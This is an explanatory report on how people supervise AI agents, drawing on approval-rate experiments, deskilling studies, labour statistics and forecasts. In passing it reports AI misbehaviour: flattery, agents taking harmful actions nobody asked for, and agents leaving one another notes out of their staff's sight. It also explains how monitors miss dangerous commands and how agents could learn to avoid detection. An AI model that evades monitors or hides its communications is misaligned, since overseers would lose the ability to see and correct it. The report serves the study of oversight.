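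Some of the trading firms' own safeguards made matters worse. Many firms' systems paused when prices moved too sharply, so that staff could check what was happening. This was prudent for each firm, but it left hardly any buyers for individual shares, whereas the exchange's halt had stopped buyers and sellers together. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. A company that switches off its own agent in an emergency could do similar damage if others depend on that agent to buy from them.

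That evening, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their pre-crash levels. Regulators later introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. People can regain control of a market long before they understand what went wrong in it. Prices had recovered within about half an hour, but the official explanation took nearly five months and was incomplete. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader in London, Navinder Singh Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the following year.

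### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of software on one of its eight servers. The Securities and Exchange Commission explained how this happened in its 2013 order against the company.

Knight had installed new trading code on seven of the servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight had stopped using years earlier but never deleted. When the market opened, the eighth server began running the old function. The function no longer tracked which orders it had completed, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into over four million trades in 154 stocks, costing Knight about $10 million a minute.

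Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed those messages as alerts. Once trading started, the staff could see that something was wrong but not what. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then started running the old function too, and the losses grew.

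The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the shares, so Knight bore most of the loss. It needed $400 million from investors to survive, and a competitor acquired it the next year. The regulator fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls on its orders. Markets as a whole coped well with the failure, but Knight had only minutes to save itself.

### Copies spread errors and corrections

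Knight's staff copied a mistake to seven more servers in a few minutes. A correction can spread just as fast. When GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI restored the earlier version for everyone in about a day. Copies can make an error more or less harmful, depending on how people find it and how long they take to fix it.

Suppose $n$ copies of an agent each make a certain error $\lambda$ times a week, people notice and report any one error with probability $d$, and the developer needs $T$ weeks to correct every copy after the first report. The expected number of errors is about

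$$\frac{1}{d} + n\lambda T.$$

Suppose each copy of an agent makes the same error once a week, people notice one error in 50, and the developer takes three days to correct the fault. People would find the fault after about 50 errors, which would take almost a year with one copy but only eight hours with 1,000. The 1,000 copies would make another 430 or so errors while the developer prepared the correction, for a total of about 480, or one for every two copies. If 1,000 companies each had to discover the fault in their own agent and never told anyone, the total would be around 50,000.

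Copies can therefore make a fault much less harmful when it appears in scattered cases, users report it, and the developer responds. They do not help in this way when one event triggers the fault everywhere at once. If a sudden rise in steel prices makes every copy place the same disastrous order within a minute, the first report will come too late to stop any of the orders.

Using several different models should help, but perhaps less than buyers expect. In a 2025 paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models. In the data from one public ranking, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make similar errors, and so did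 the most accurate models, even when they came from different developers. If a company has one model check another's orders, the checker may make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

These were answers to test questions, though, and models can differ greatly in what they do. Gemini, running a radio station for Andon Labs, played a Nazi marching song at a listener's request and apologised after other listeners explained what it was. Andon Labs then replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time. Variety among models can therefore prevent some shared failures.

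### Trading programs and general agents

Trading and pricing programs are a limited guide to what general agents might do. The selling program in the Flash Crash could only sell, and a petrol station's software can only change a price. An agent in the Arena can also email its rivals, invent a quote, or write itself a policy of hiding deliveries. This gives it many more ways to cause harm, and fewer of them show up in price data.

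General agents are also much slower than the high-speed traders of 2010, which exchanged thousands of contracts in a second. In Vending-Bench, agents exchange roughly 8 to 16 messages per simulated day. Purchasing agents therefore probably couldn't disrupt the market for steel as suddenly as the Flash Crash, at least while each decision takes a language model several seconds or minutes. Slower agents give people more time to step in, but people have to read what the agents wrote to understand what they are doing.

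The most important difference for control may be where the transactions take place. Reid and colleagues distinguish between agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that share agreed rules, and agents on the open internet, which has no central authority. Traders on a stock exchange share agreed rules, and every order passes through the exchange's computers, so the exchange can stop all trading at once and cancel trades afterwards. The appliance company's agent buys steel by email, so its orders don't pass through an exchange. A marketplace that suspended the agent couldn't stop it from writing to the supplier directly.

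## How people supervise agents in daily work

If an agent buys steel by email, no exchange can halt it, so the company's own staff have to notice and correct its mistakes. The most detailed records of this supervision come from programming, where companies began using agents earlier than in most other fields.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how much freedom people give its agents. Most of the findings concern Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, it asked for permission before each action unless the user had turned on automatic approval, and the user could interrupt it while it worked. Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as editing a file or sending an email) by agents that its customers had built. Claude classified the records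 to protect users' privacy, and Anthropic could check Claude's classifications only against internal data.

Experienced users approved fewer actions by hand but interrupted more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. People with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

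The longest turns also got longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It fell somewhat after mid-January, possibly because the number of users doubled and people returned from holidays to more narrowly defined work. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

These figures could mean that people give up control as they get used to an agent, or that they learn where to focus their attention. Anthropic leans towards the second reading. A new user who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. Only 0.8% of the customers' tool calls appeared irreversible, so stepping in late is often good enough.

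The data on customers' agents give some support to the first reading. A person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. The overall figure was 73%, which is an upper bound because Claude sometimes counted a person as involved when nobody was.

The rise in interruptions is also weaker evidence of good supervision than it looks. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, so if they do it for the same reasons as everyone else, they stop Claude to inform or correct it in only about 3% of turns. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who distrust the agent probably give up long before their 750th session, so the experienced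 group may have been more trusting from the start.

To find out whether switching to automatic approval weakens people's control over an agent, researchers could follow the same people for several months, plant errors in the agent's work and record how many each person stops in time. People who catch fewer errors after the switch have lost some control, even if they interrupt the agent often, while those who catch as many as before have only changed how they supervise.

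By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 62% of users had used that setting or told Claude to stop asking about commands. On 14 August, Anthropic began making "auto mode", in which another AI model checks the agent's actions, the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The share of sessions without human approval is now a weak measure of how much users trust the agent, because users get auto mode without choosing it.

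### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of permission requests, but gives no sample size or period. By August, Anthropic put the rate at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most requests are for routine, safe commands. Suppose users never refuse a good request. They would approve 97% of requests if 3% were bad and they caught all of those, but also if 20% were bad and they caught only 15% of those. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to know which requests were bad.

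Anthropic arranged this in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on a coding task, and partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what for. They refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

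| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Keeping human approval alongside the automatic check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught here from 89.0% to just 89.6%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed. They would have caught about 17 if they had done as well on these as on the rest, so people and software seem to have struggled with some of the same commands.

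The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many requests stop paying close attention to new ones. Part of the decline may come from differences between testers, because those who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner. But even the early rate is poor, and real users have plenty of time to get tired, since Anthropic found elsewhere that they spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code.

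Anthropic sells the automatic check, so it has an interest in this result. The testers also had less at stake than a programmer protecting her own database, who would probably be more careful. Still, to match the software, she would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

People don't approve everything, though. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of these users may have just changed their minds, but the rejections suggest that people do think about a request when there is something to think about. If so, the people who turned on automatic approval gave up a check that caught very little, and they could regain some control by spending the time they save on reviewing plans. Individual actions would still need some other check.

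### Agents that stop every few steps

Many companies give their agents much less freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had an agent in real or pilot use. Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten, including 47% who said fewer than five.

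The best-known result is that 74% relied mainly on human checks to evaluate their agents' work. That is 23 of the 31 people who answered the question, and respondents could choose several methods. Even if the 31 were typical, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. They may not have been typical, since many probably came from the researchers' professional networks.

In the interviews, teams said they kept people involved because reliability was their biggest problem. They dealt with it by limiting what the agents could do. At one company, an agent investigates faults in computer systems and writes a report, but engineers decide whether to change anything. Some teams have a second model rate each answer, then send the doubtful answers and a random sample of the rest to experts.

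Teams often also had no good alternative to human checks. A programmer can run tests on an agent's code within minutes, but a team whose agent handled insurance approvals learned of the agent's mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients. Pan and colleagues think human checks could last as a deliberate design choice, but some companies may drop them as soon as automatic tests improve. The survey also ended in October 2025, before the current generation of agents.

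More recent survey data suggest that companies can also become more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 75% of companies using autonomous agents let them make some changes to live software after automatic tests alone, or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. Practice is unlikely to have changed so much in a month, and the two surveys may have reached different kinds of companies. But the drop is a reason not to assume that companies will always delegate more.

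*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) is a study of more than 20 companies based on interviews from 2023 to 2025. It was published in April 2026, earlier than EconoTimes's October coverage suggests. The workers who moved into supervision include some customer service staff, who now watch a chatbot talk to customers instead of doing the talking. Armstrong and Shah compare this to machinists who stopped operating mills by hand and began overseeing computer-controlled ones.

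The study found no consistent effect on the skills people needed. Some tools were meant to let less experienced people do a task, while others required as much expertise as before or more. The new supervisory work could be interesting, such as working out why a system had failed, or it could be hours of tedious reading, and employers had a lot of say in which. Many interviewees were managers, not the staff who did the checking, so the study is better evidence of how companies have rearranged jobs than of how many errors anyone catches.

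### Experts who adopt the agent's view

Fatigue can explain why people approve a dangerous command after fifty harmless ones. But people may also defer to an agent when they are paying attention, and experts do too. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, working with Anthropic, tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an experiment in which each analyst used Claude Code to work out whether an advisory programme had made farms more productive, and then recommended expanding or ending it. The analysts faced four choices, each between two reasonable options, such as measuring the harvest per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly, and the analysts didn't know that it had a preference.

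The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

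Both options were defensible and nobody accepted an error, so this isn't quite automation bias in the usual sense. Following the agent may even have been sensible. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that about 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller than the effect on the four choices, at 17 percentage points, and could be due to chance. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The effect on the four choices is large enough that it is unlikely to depend on that.

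The result matters more for human influence than for accuracy. Coin flips in the trial gave different analysts' agents different preferences, but copies of a commercial model would tend to share the same ones. If experts who would otherwise split evenly on a question all used agents that leaned the same way, and followed them as often as these analysts did, 86% would reach the same answer. To an outsider, this would look like a strong consensus among independent experts. Asking the experts how they decided would not reveal the agents' influence, since most of them wouldn't mention it.

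Software can also lead experts to make mistakes. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers with the software. Because that group was so small, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result fits the finding of Herdagdelen and colleagues that good experts are not automatically good at checking a machine's work.

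### Skills that fade without practice

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operators get, but they still have to take over in the rare, difficult cases it can't handle.

The clearest recent example comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies at four Polish clinics by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. They compared examinations done without AI before and after the clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. Before its introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations. After the AI had been in regular use for up to three months, they found one in 22.4%. If the patients in the two periods were similar, doctors working without the AI were missing an adenoma in about six more patients out of every hundred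 than before.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so other changes at the clinics, such as a heavier workload, could explain part of the decline. It also doesn't show that patients did worse overall, since the AI helped with other examinations. But it does measure how well doctors work without the AI, and a company would need to know the same about its own staff before switching off its agents.

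In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's idea to agents. They argue that supervising an agent wears down abilities the supervisor needs, including attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the job. A person using an agent has to pursue her own goal while also checking that the agent acts safely, and it produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can read them, so she takes shortcuts. For instance, programmers may treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes the tests.

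Mitchell and colleagues also describe how this could get worse. Developers can use people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour agents that sound confident and write summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careless approval more likely. At the approval rate in Anthropic's experiment, 86% of the dangerous commands would count as good work. Mitchell and colleagues don't show that this feedback loop has happened with agents, though users' ratings did help make GPT-4o too flattering.

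Some of their evidence is indirect, including research on essay writing and older kinds of automation, and programmers' own accounts of losing concentration. None of this measures how well the same people supervise agents after a year or two. Critics might also reply that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that its abilities may change faster than people can learn its weaknesses.

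### Whether better tools can restore oversight

The strongest evidence that better tools can make agents safer to use comes from automatic checks. Anthropic had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result agrees with the controlled experiment.

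In an earlier test, the automatic check missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not realise that this could mean permanently overwriting the project's history. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but points out that the check let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the larger experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

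These checks mostly replace human oversight of individual actions. Whether people end up with more control depends on what they do with the attention they save. Among Anthropic's business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes than others. They may already have been more productive, but if auto mode causes the increase, some of the saved time is going into extra work that somebody has to review.

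Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary but doubt they are enough. An explanation helps only if the reader has the energy and knowledge to question it, and a fluent one can make people trust a wrong answer. They suggest asking people to write down their own view before seeing the agent's, which might have helped the analysts in the trial. But Herdagdelen and colleagues found that forming a view first didn't reliably protect people, since many changed their minds. Other proposals would change the workplace by giving people regular breaks, using reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work, and rewarding careful checking instead of fast output.

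Planted errors are probably the most useful of their suggestions, because they measure oversight directly. The appliance company could slip 20 bad orders a month into its agent's work. On average, a reviewer who catches 90% of them would miss two and one who catches 50% would miss ten, so the manager would soon know which kind she had. She couldn't reliably distinguish 90% from 80% in one month. She would also be monitoring her staff closely, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such records to judge performance.

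Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the job without AI. If one of the company's three buyers placed orders by hand one day a week, that would take one of their 15 combined working days, or about 7% of their time. The company would then still have a buyer who could take over from the agent. A company competing on cost may be tempted to save that 7%, especially if its agent has worked well for years.

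## Economic statistics and forecasts on the human share of decisions

The appliance company can test whether its buyers still know their trade by having them place orders by hand for a day. Nobody can run that test on a whole economy, so people who worry about gradual disempowerment often turn to two national statistics, workers' share of income and consumers' share of spending. For the United States, these are usually given as roughly 60% and 70%. Both statistics measure who receives or spends money, not who makes the decisions.

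### Labour's share of income

The labour share is the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. It was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This preliminary figure covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of GDP. It leaves out government and non-profit organisations, so it isn't directly comparable with estimates for the whole economy.

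Most of the decline in the US labour share happened before companies had AI agents. The share was about 65% in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), and still 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american workers*. An index of the same series, FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, implies that it had fallen to about 56.5% by 2017, which means roughly two thirds of the fall since 2000 came years before ChatGPT. GDN Online attributes the long decline to factors such as weaker unions and globalisation.

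The index also implies that the share fell by about 0.9 percentage points in the past year, or 1.6% of its level. A little arithmetic shows where this came from:

$$\text{labour share} = \frac{\text{total pay}}{\text{value of output}} = \frac{\text{labour cost per unit}}{\text{price per unit}}$$

Labour cost per unit rose 2.4% over the year. Since labour's share fell by 1.6%, companies' prices must have risen by about 4%. Output per hour grew 2.1%, almost exactly its average since 1947. If agents were replacing workers on a large scale, it should be growing unusually fast. It did grow at an annual rate of 3.6% in the latest quarter, but quarterly figures vary widely, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has just revised the previous quarter's from 1.4% to 2.1%.

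A continued fall in labour's share would matter because companies and governments would depend less on workers, and so have less reason to listen to them. It wouldn't mean that AI systems had taken the money, since people own the companies that earn the profits. Nor would it mean that workers were poorer, as their hourly pay rose 1.0% last year after inflation. People could also lose influence while the share held steady. If the appliance company kept its three buyers on full pay but they approved every order without reading it, labour's share wouldn't change.

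### Consumer spending

Consumer spending made up about 68% of American GDP in 2025. This share can fall for harmless reasons. Suppose GDP is $100 and consumers spend $68 of it. If companies then spend an extra $10 on data centres and nothing else changes, GDP rises to $110 and consumers' share drops to 62%, though they buy as much as before. A fall would be more worrying if it lasted for many years, if people's purchases also stopped growing, and if the new investment mainly served other AI-run companies.

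A steady share wouldn't be very reassuring either. The statistic includes things that consumers don't pay for directly, such as medical care covered by Medicare. And if a household's agent picked its food, insurance and holidays, those purchases would still count as consumer spending, because national accounts don't record who chose them.

### The missing office jobs

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth before the pandemic would predict. This estimate comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think companies have mostly stopped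 hiring rather than dismissed workers.

The 1.5 million is the gap between actual white-collar employment, about 31.9 million, and a projection of about 33.4 million that extends the 2005 to 2019 trend. The size of the gap depends heavily on that projection. If annual growth after 2019 would have been 0.2 percentage points lower anyway, the projection would be about 32.9 million, and the gap would be almost a third smaller.

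AI is only one possible cause of the decline. The researchers also point to higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. AI agents can't explain how the decline began, because in the spring of 2023 they could do hardly any office work on their own. They may explain more of the decline since then.

The figures on junior jobs are somewhat better evidence. In the year to June 2026, the share of job postings for entry-level work was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the broader economy. Interest rates affect every industry, so they can't easily account for the whole difference. However, some industries that use AI widely, such as software, also hired unusually heavily during the pandemic.

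*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research. Studies of the whole economy found relative stability, while studies of the most exposed industries found that companies hired fewer juniors and kept or added senior staff. Most of this evidence predates companies' use of autonomous agents. If the pattern continues, it will affect oversight only later, when the senior staff retire and there are too few experienced people to replace them.

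### Work given to agents

Figures on AI use come closer to measuring the human share of decisions, but still don't measure it directly. Across the countries with data, 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% two years earlier, according to OECD figures in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026). That share will pass 50% around 2030 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, or around 2027 if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate. But the OECD figure gives equal weight to a firm that uses a chatbot to polish its emails and one that hands all its purchasing over to AI.

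Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Raw computing power grew 2.6 times, so each unit of it ran about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If a company's use of agents grew as fast as this capacity and its staff checked the same number of actions as before, a company that had been checking 2% of its agents' actions would be checking about 0.4% a year later.

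Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees if they ran today's best models day and night. If all of the United States' knowledge workers, about 100 million people, did nothing but supervise, each would have between 1.4 and 7 hours of agent work to follow for every hour of their own, and agents also get more done in an hour than people do. Other countries would share the supervision, though, and Li and Bye warn that companies may not find enough useful work for so many agents.

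Capacity is a poor guide to use, but use also appears to be growing. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that long agent tasks now dominate the traffic of AI models in commercial use, and that enterprise spending on OpenAI's agents overtook spending on ChatGPT in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Few workplaces resemble an AI company, so that growth rate is probably better evidence of how fast delegation can grow than of how fast it is growing elsewhere.

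All of this is money that people spend on agents. Money that agents spend would be more informative, but it is much harder to count because a card payment looks the same whether a person or an agent chose the goods. The best-documented purchases by agents are still tiny, like the $15,000 that Gemini spent on supplies for the café in Stockholm. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a vast agent economy that mixes freely with the human one, with agents trading with one another too fast for people to oversee directly. Their paper develops a framework for such an economy but does not measure one.

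### Decisions that no person reviews

Lost jobs, delegated tasks and unreviewed decisions are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but they don't have to. Suppose three companies each employ three buyers and place 2,000 orders a quarter.

| What the company does | Jobs lost | Orders an agent places | Orders nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses two buyers and has the third check every order | 2 | 2,000 | 0 |
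| Keeps all three buyers but gives them other work | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Closes the department and pays human buyers abroad | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Employment statistics would show the largest job loss at the third company, which doesn't use AI, and none at the second, where oversight of individual orders has ended. Only the last column measures oversight, and hardly anyone collects that data. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) concludes that comparable worldwide data on delegated tasks and on how often people override AI don't yet exist.

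Individual companies have better records. In Anthropic's study of its customers' agents, at least 27% of tool calls had no person involved. This estimate comes from one developer and covers one period, and many of those calls were probably trivial.

Even a complete count of reviewed decisions would overstate people's influence. Tony Bader, an executive writing for the World Economic Forum, gives the example of a procurement director who approves a supplier from a list that an AI has already ranked. Bader recommends that companies record who signed and what the AI ranked, filtered and summarised. Companies could also test how much the ranking affects the director's choices by randomly shuffling the order of, say, five suppliers that are about equally good. A director who ignores the order will pick the top supplier about 20% of the time. If she picks the top one 70% of the time, whichever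 supplier that is, the order is determining most of her choices.

### How fast the change might come

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts for advanced AI sharply earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

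The forecasters' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, although METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters' methods give dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods use data from Anthropic.

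The group's forecasts have also changed a lot in a short time, so they could easily change again, in either direction. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made only slight changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and felt somewhat more confident. Under even their most aggressive model at that time, the acceleration they inferred three months later had less than a 4% chance of happening.

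Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects this to take longer. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but full automation is a harder milestone to reach than a superhuman researcher, so the two camps disagree less than the dates 2027 and 2040 suggest.

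AI could also become very capable well before companies reorganise around it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that nothing an AI company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, the economy will change more slowly than the models do, and people will have more time to notice the changes.

How much longer matters, because statistics lag behind events. At last year's pace, the labour share would take about 15 years to fall from 53% to 40%. If Erdil's median forecast is right, governments would have a decade or more to notice such a trend, argue about its causes and respond. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, the important decisions could come before anyone could tell the trend from noise. An annual survey published six months after the year ends describes that year's January a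 year and a half late. If capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would be almost ten times as large by then.

A slow shift to AI agents may be harder to undo than a fast one, although a fast one is harder to notice in time. If agents took over purchasing within two years, most of the former buyers would still be of working age and could return to their jobs within weeks. If the change took fifteen years, many would have retired by the end, and the others' knowledge of the market would be out of date.

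### Four better indicators

Companies and statistical agencies could measure the loss of control much more directly than they do now, using four indicators that would each test a different part of the argument.

| Indicator | Reading that would support the thesis | Reading that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted serious errors that people stop in time | Falls as agents take on more work | Holds steady, even if people review fewer actions |
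| How far results change when owners change their instructions | Agents or market pressure cancel most of the change | Results follow the new instructions closely |
| Cost and time to run an essential department without agents for a week | Rises every year, or nobody can do it | Stays affordable, with staff who know the work |
| Value of purchases for which no person chose or approved the supplier | Grows quickly, including large and irreversible purchases | Stays small, or consists of routine purchases within limits that people set |

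The share of planted errors that people catch is probably the easiest statistic to start with. If 100 companies each planted 20 errors a year, the 2,000 results would give an average accurate to within about two percentage points, or somewhat less accurate if the companies differed a lot. A fall from 50% to 40% would be obvious within a year. Each company would have to include errors that its automatic checks miss, since those are the ones it needs people to catch.

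The second needs an experiment. The appliance company's owners could randomly choose half of its product lines and tell the agent to favour suppliers within 200 kilometres for those lines. If the local share of purchases rose from 20% to 60% for those lines and stayed at 20% for the rest, the owners would still have influence, even if they had never read a purchase order. If the share rose only to 22%, they would have to find out whether the agent had ignored them or there were no good suppliers nearby.

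A rise in purchases made without human approval means little by itself, because people could let agents buy almost everything and still keep control, as long as the agents followed their instructions and people could take over again. If people also caught fewer errors and found it harder to manage without agents, the combination would be much stronger evidence of a gradual loss of control than any fall in the labour share.

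## Laws and technical measures meant to keep people in control

Developers, researchers and legislators have suggested many measures to keep people in control of AI agents. Most protect one part of human oversight: seeing what an agent does, judging it, stopping it, or reversing its effects. Companies have tried some of these measures on working agents, but published results are rare.

### Seeing which agent acted

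If the appliance company runs 200 copies of its purchasing agent through one shared account and one of them orders the wrong steel, the log will show only that "purchasing" placed the order. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each copy its own identity, recording its actions under that identity, and linking it to a named person who is responsible for it. The technology already exists, so this should be fairly cheap within one company.

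Tracking what AI agents do is harder between companies than within one, because the buyer and the seller keep separate records. Each could cryptographically sign its part of a shared log. A signature stops a company from quietly changing an entry once a dispute begins, though it doesn't prove that the entry is true.

Some payment companies already identify agents. Since January 2026, Mastercard's Agent Pay has let some Australian cardholders authorise an agent to buy things, and the shop and the banks can tell that an agent made the purchase. If such systems spread, statisticians could count what agents spend. Elsewhere, identification is often poor. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

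Agents also pass work to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that each agent monitor the one it delegates to and send a signed report up the chain. The person at the top then relies on every agent in between. If each agent passes on 90% of the problems it learns about, the person hears about 81% of the problems that must go through two agents and 59% of those that must go through five.

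Records also help only if someone reads them. Fortune (2026) reported in August that, before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had left one another notes on a message board for months without the staff knowing. OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its highest-risk work, and it has since widened its monitoring.

### Judging more work than people can read

Reid and colleagues call it "oversight saturation" when agents produce more than their reviewers can check and review becomes a formality. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

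One remedy is to limit how much work each reviewer receives. When there is more work than the limit allows, the company has to slow its agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. If the appliance company's agents could place 60,000 orders a quarter, the company would have to hold back 45,000 of them or hire nine more buyers. Few companies would adopt such a limit voluntarily while their competitors' agents ran at full speed.

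Sending people only the risky orders and letting software approve the rest costs less. Automatic checks have better evidence than the other measures here, since they stopped far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's experiment. Adding more AI reviewers may not make these checks much safer, though. In research that Reid and colleagues cite, one persuasive hostile agent lowered the accuracy of a group of debating agents by 10 to 40 percentage points. Reid and colleagues also advise developers not to use a monitor's scores in training, because an agent could learn to avoid detection instead of behaving better.

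AI can also help people judge agents' work for themselves by searching, grouping and summarising the agents' records. Some of these tools may speed up review without improving reviewers' understanding, so a company could test them by asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a finished job, and why, and then scoring their answers.

### Limiting what agents may do

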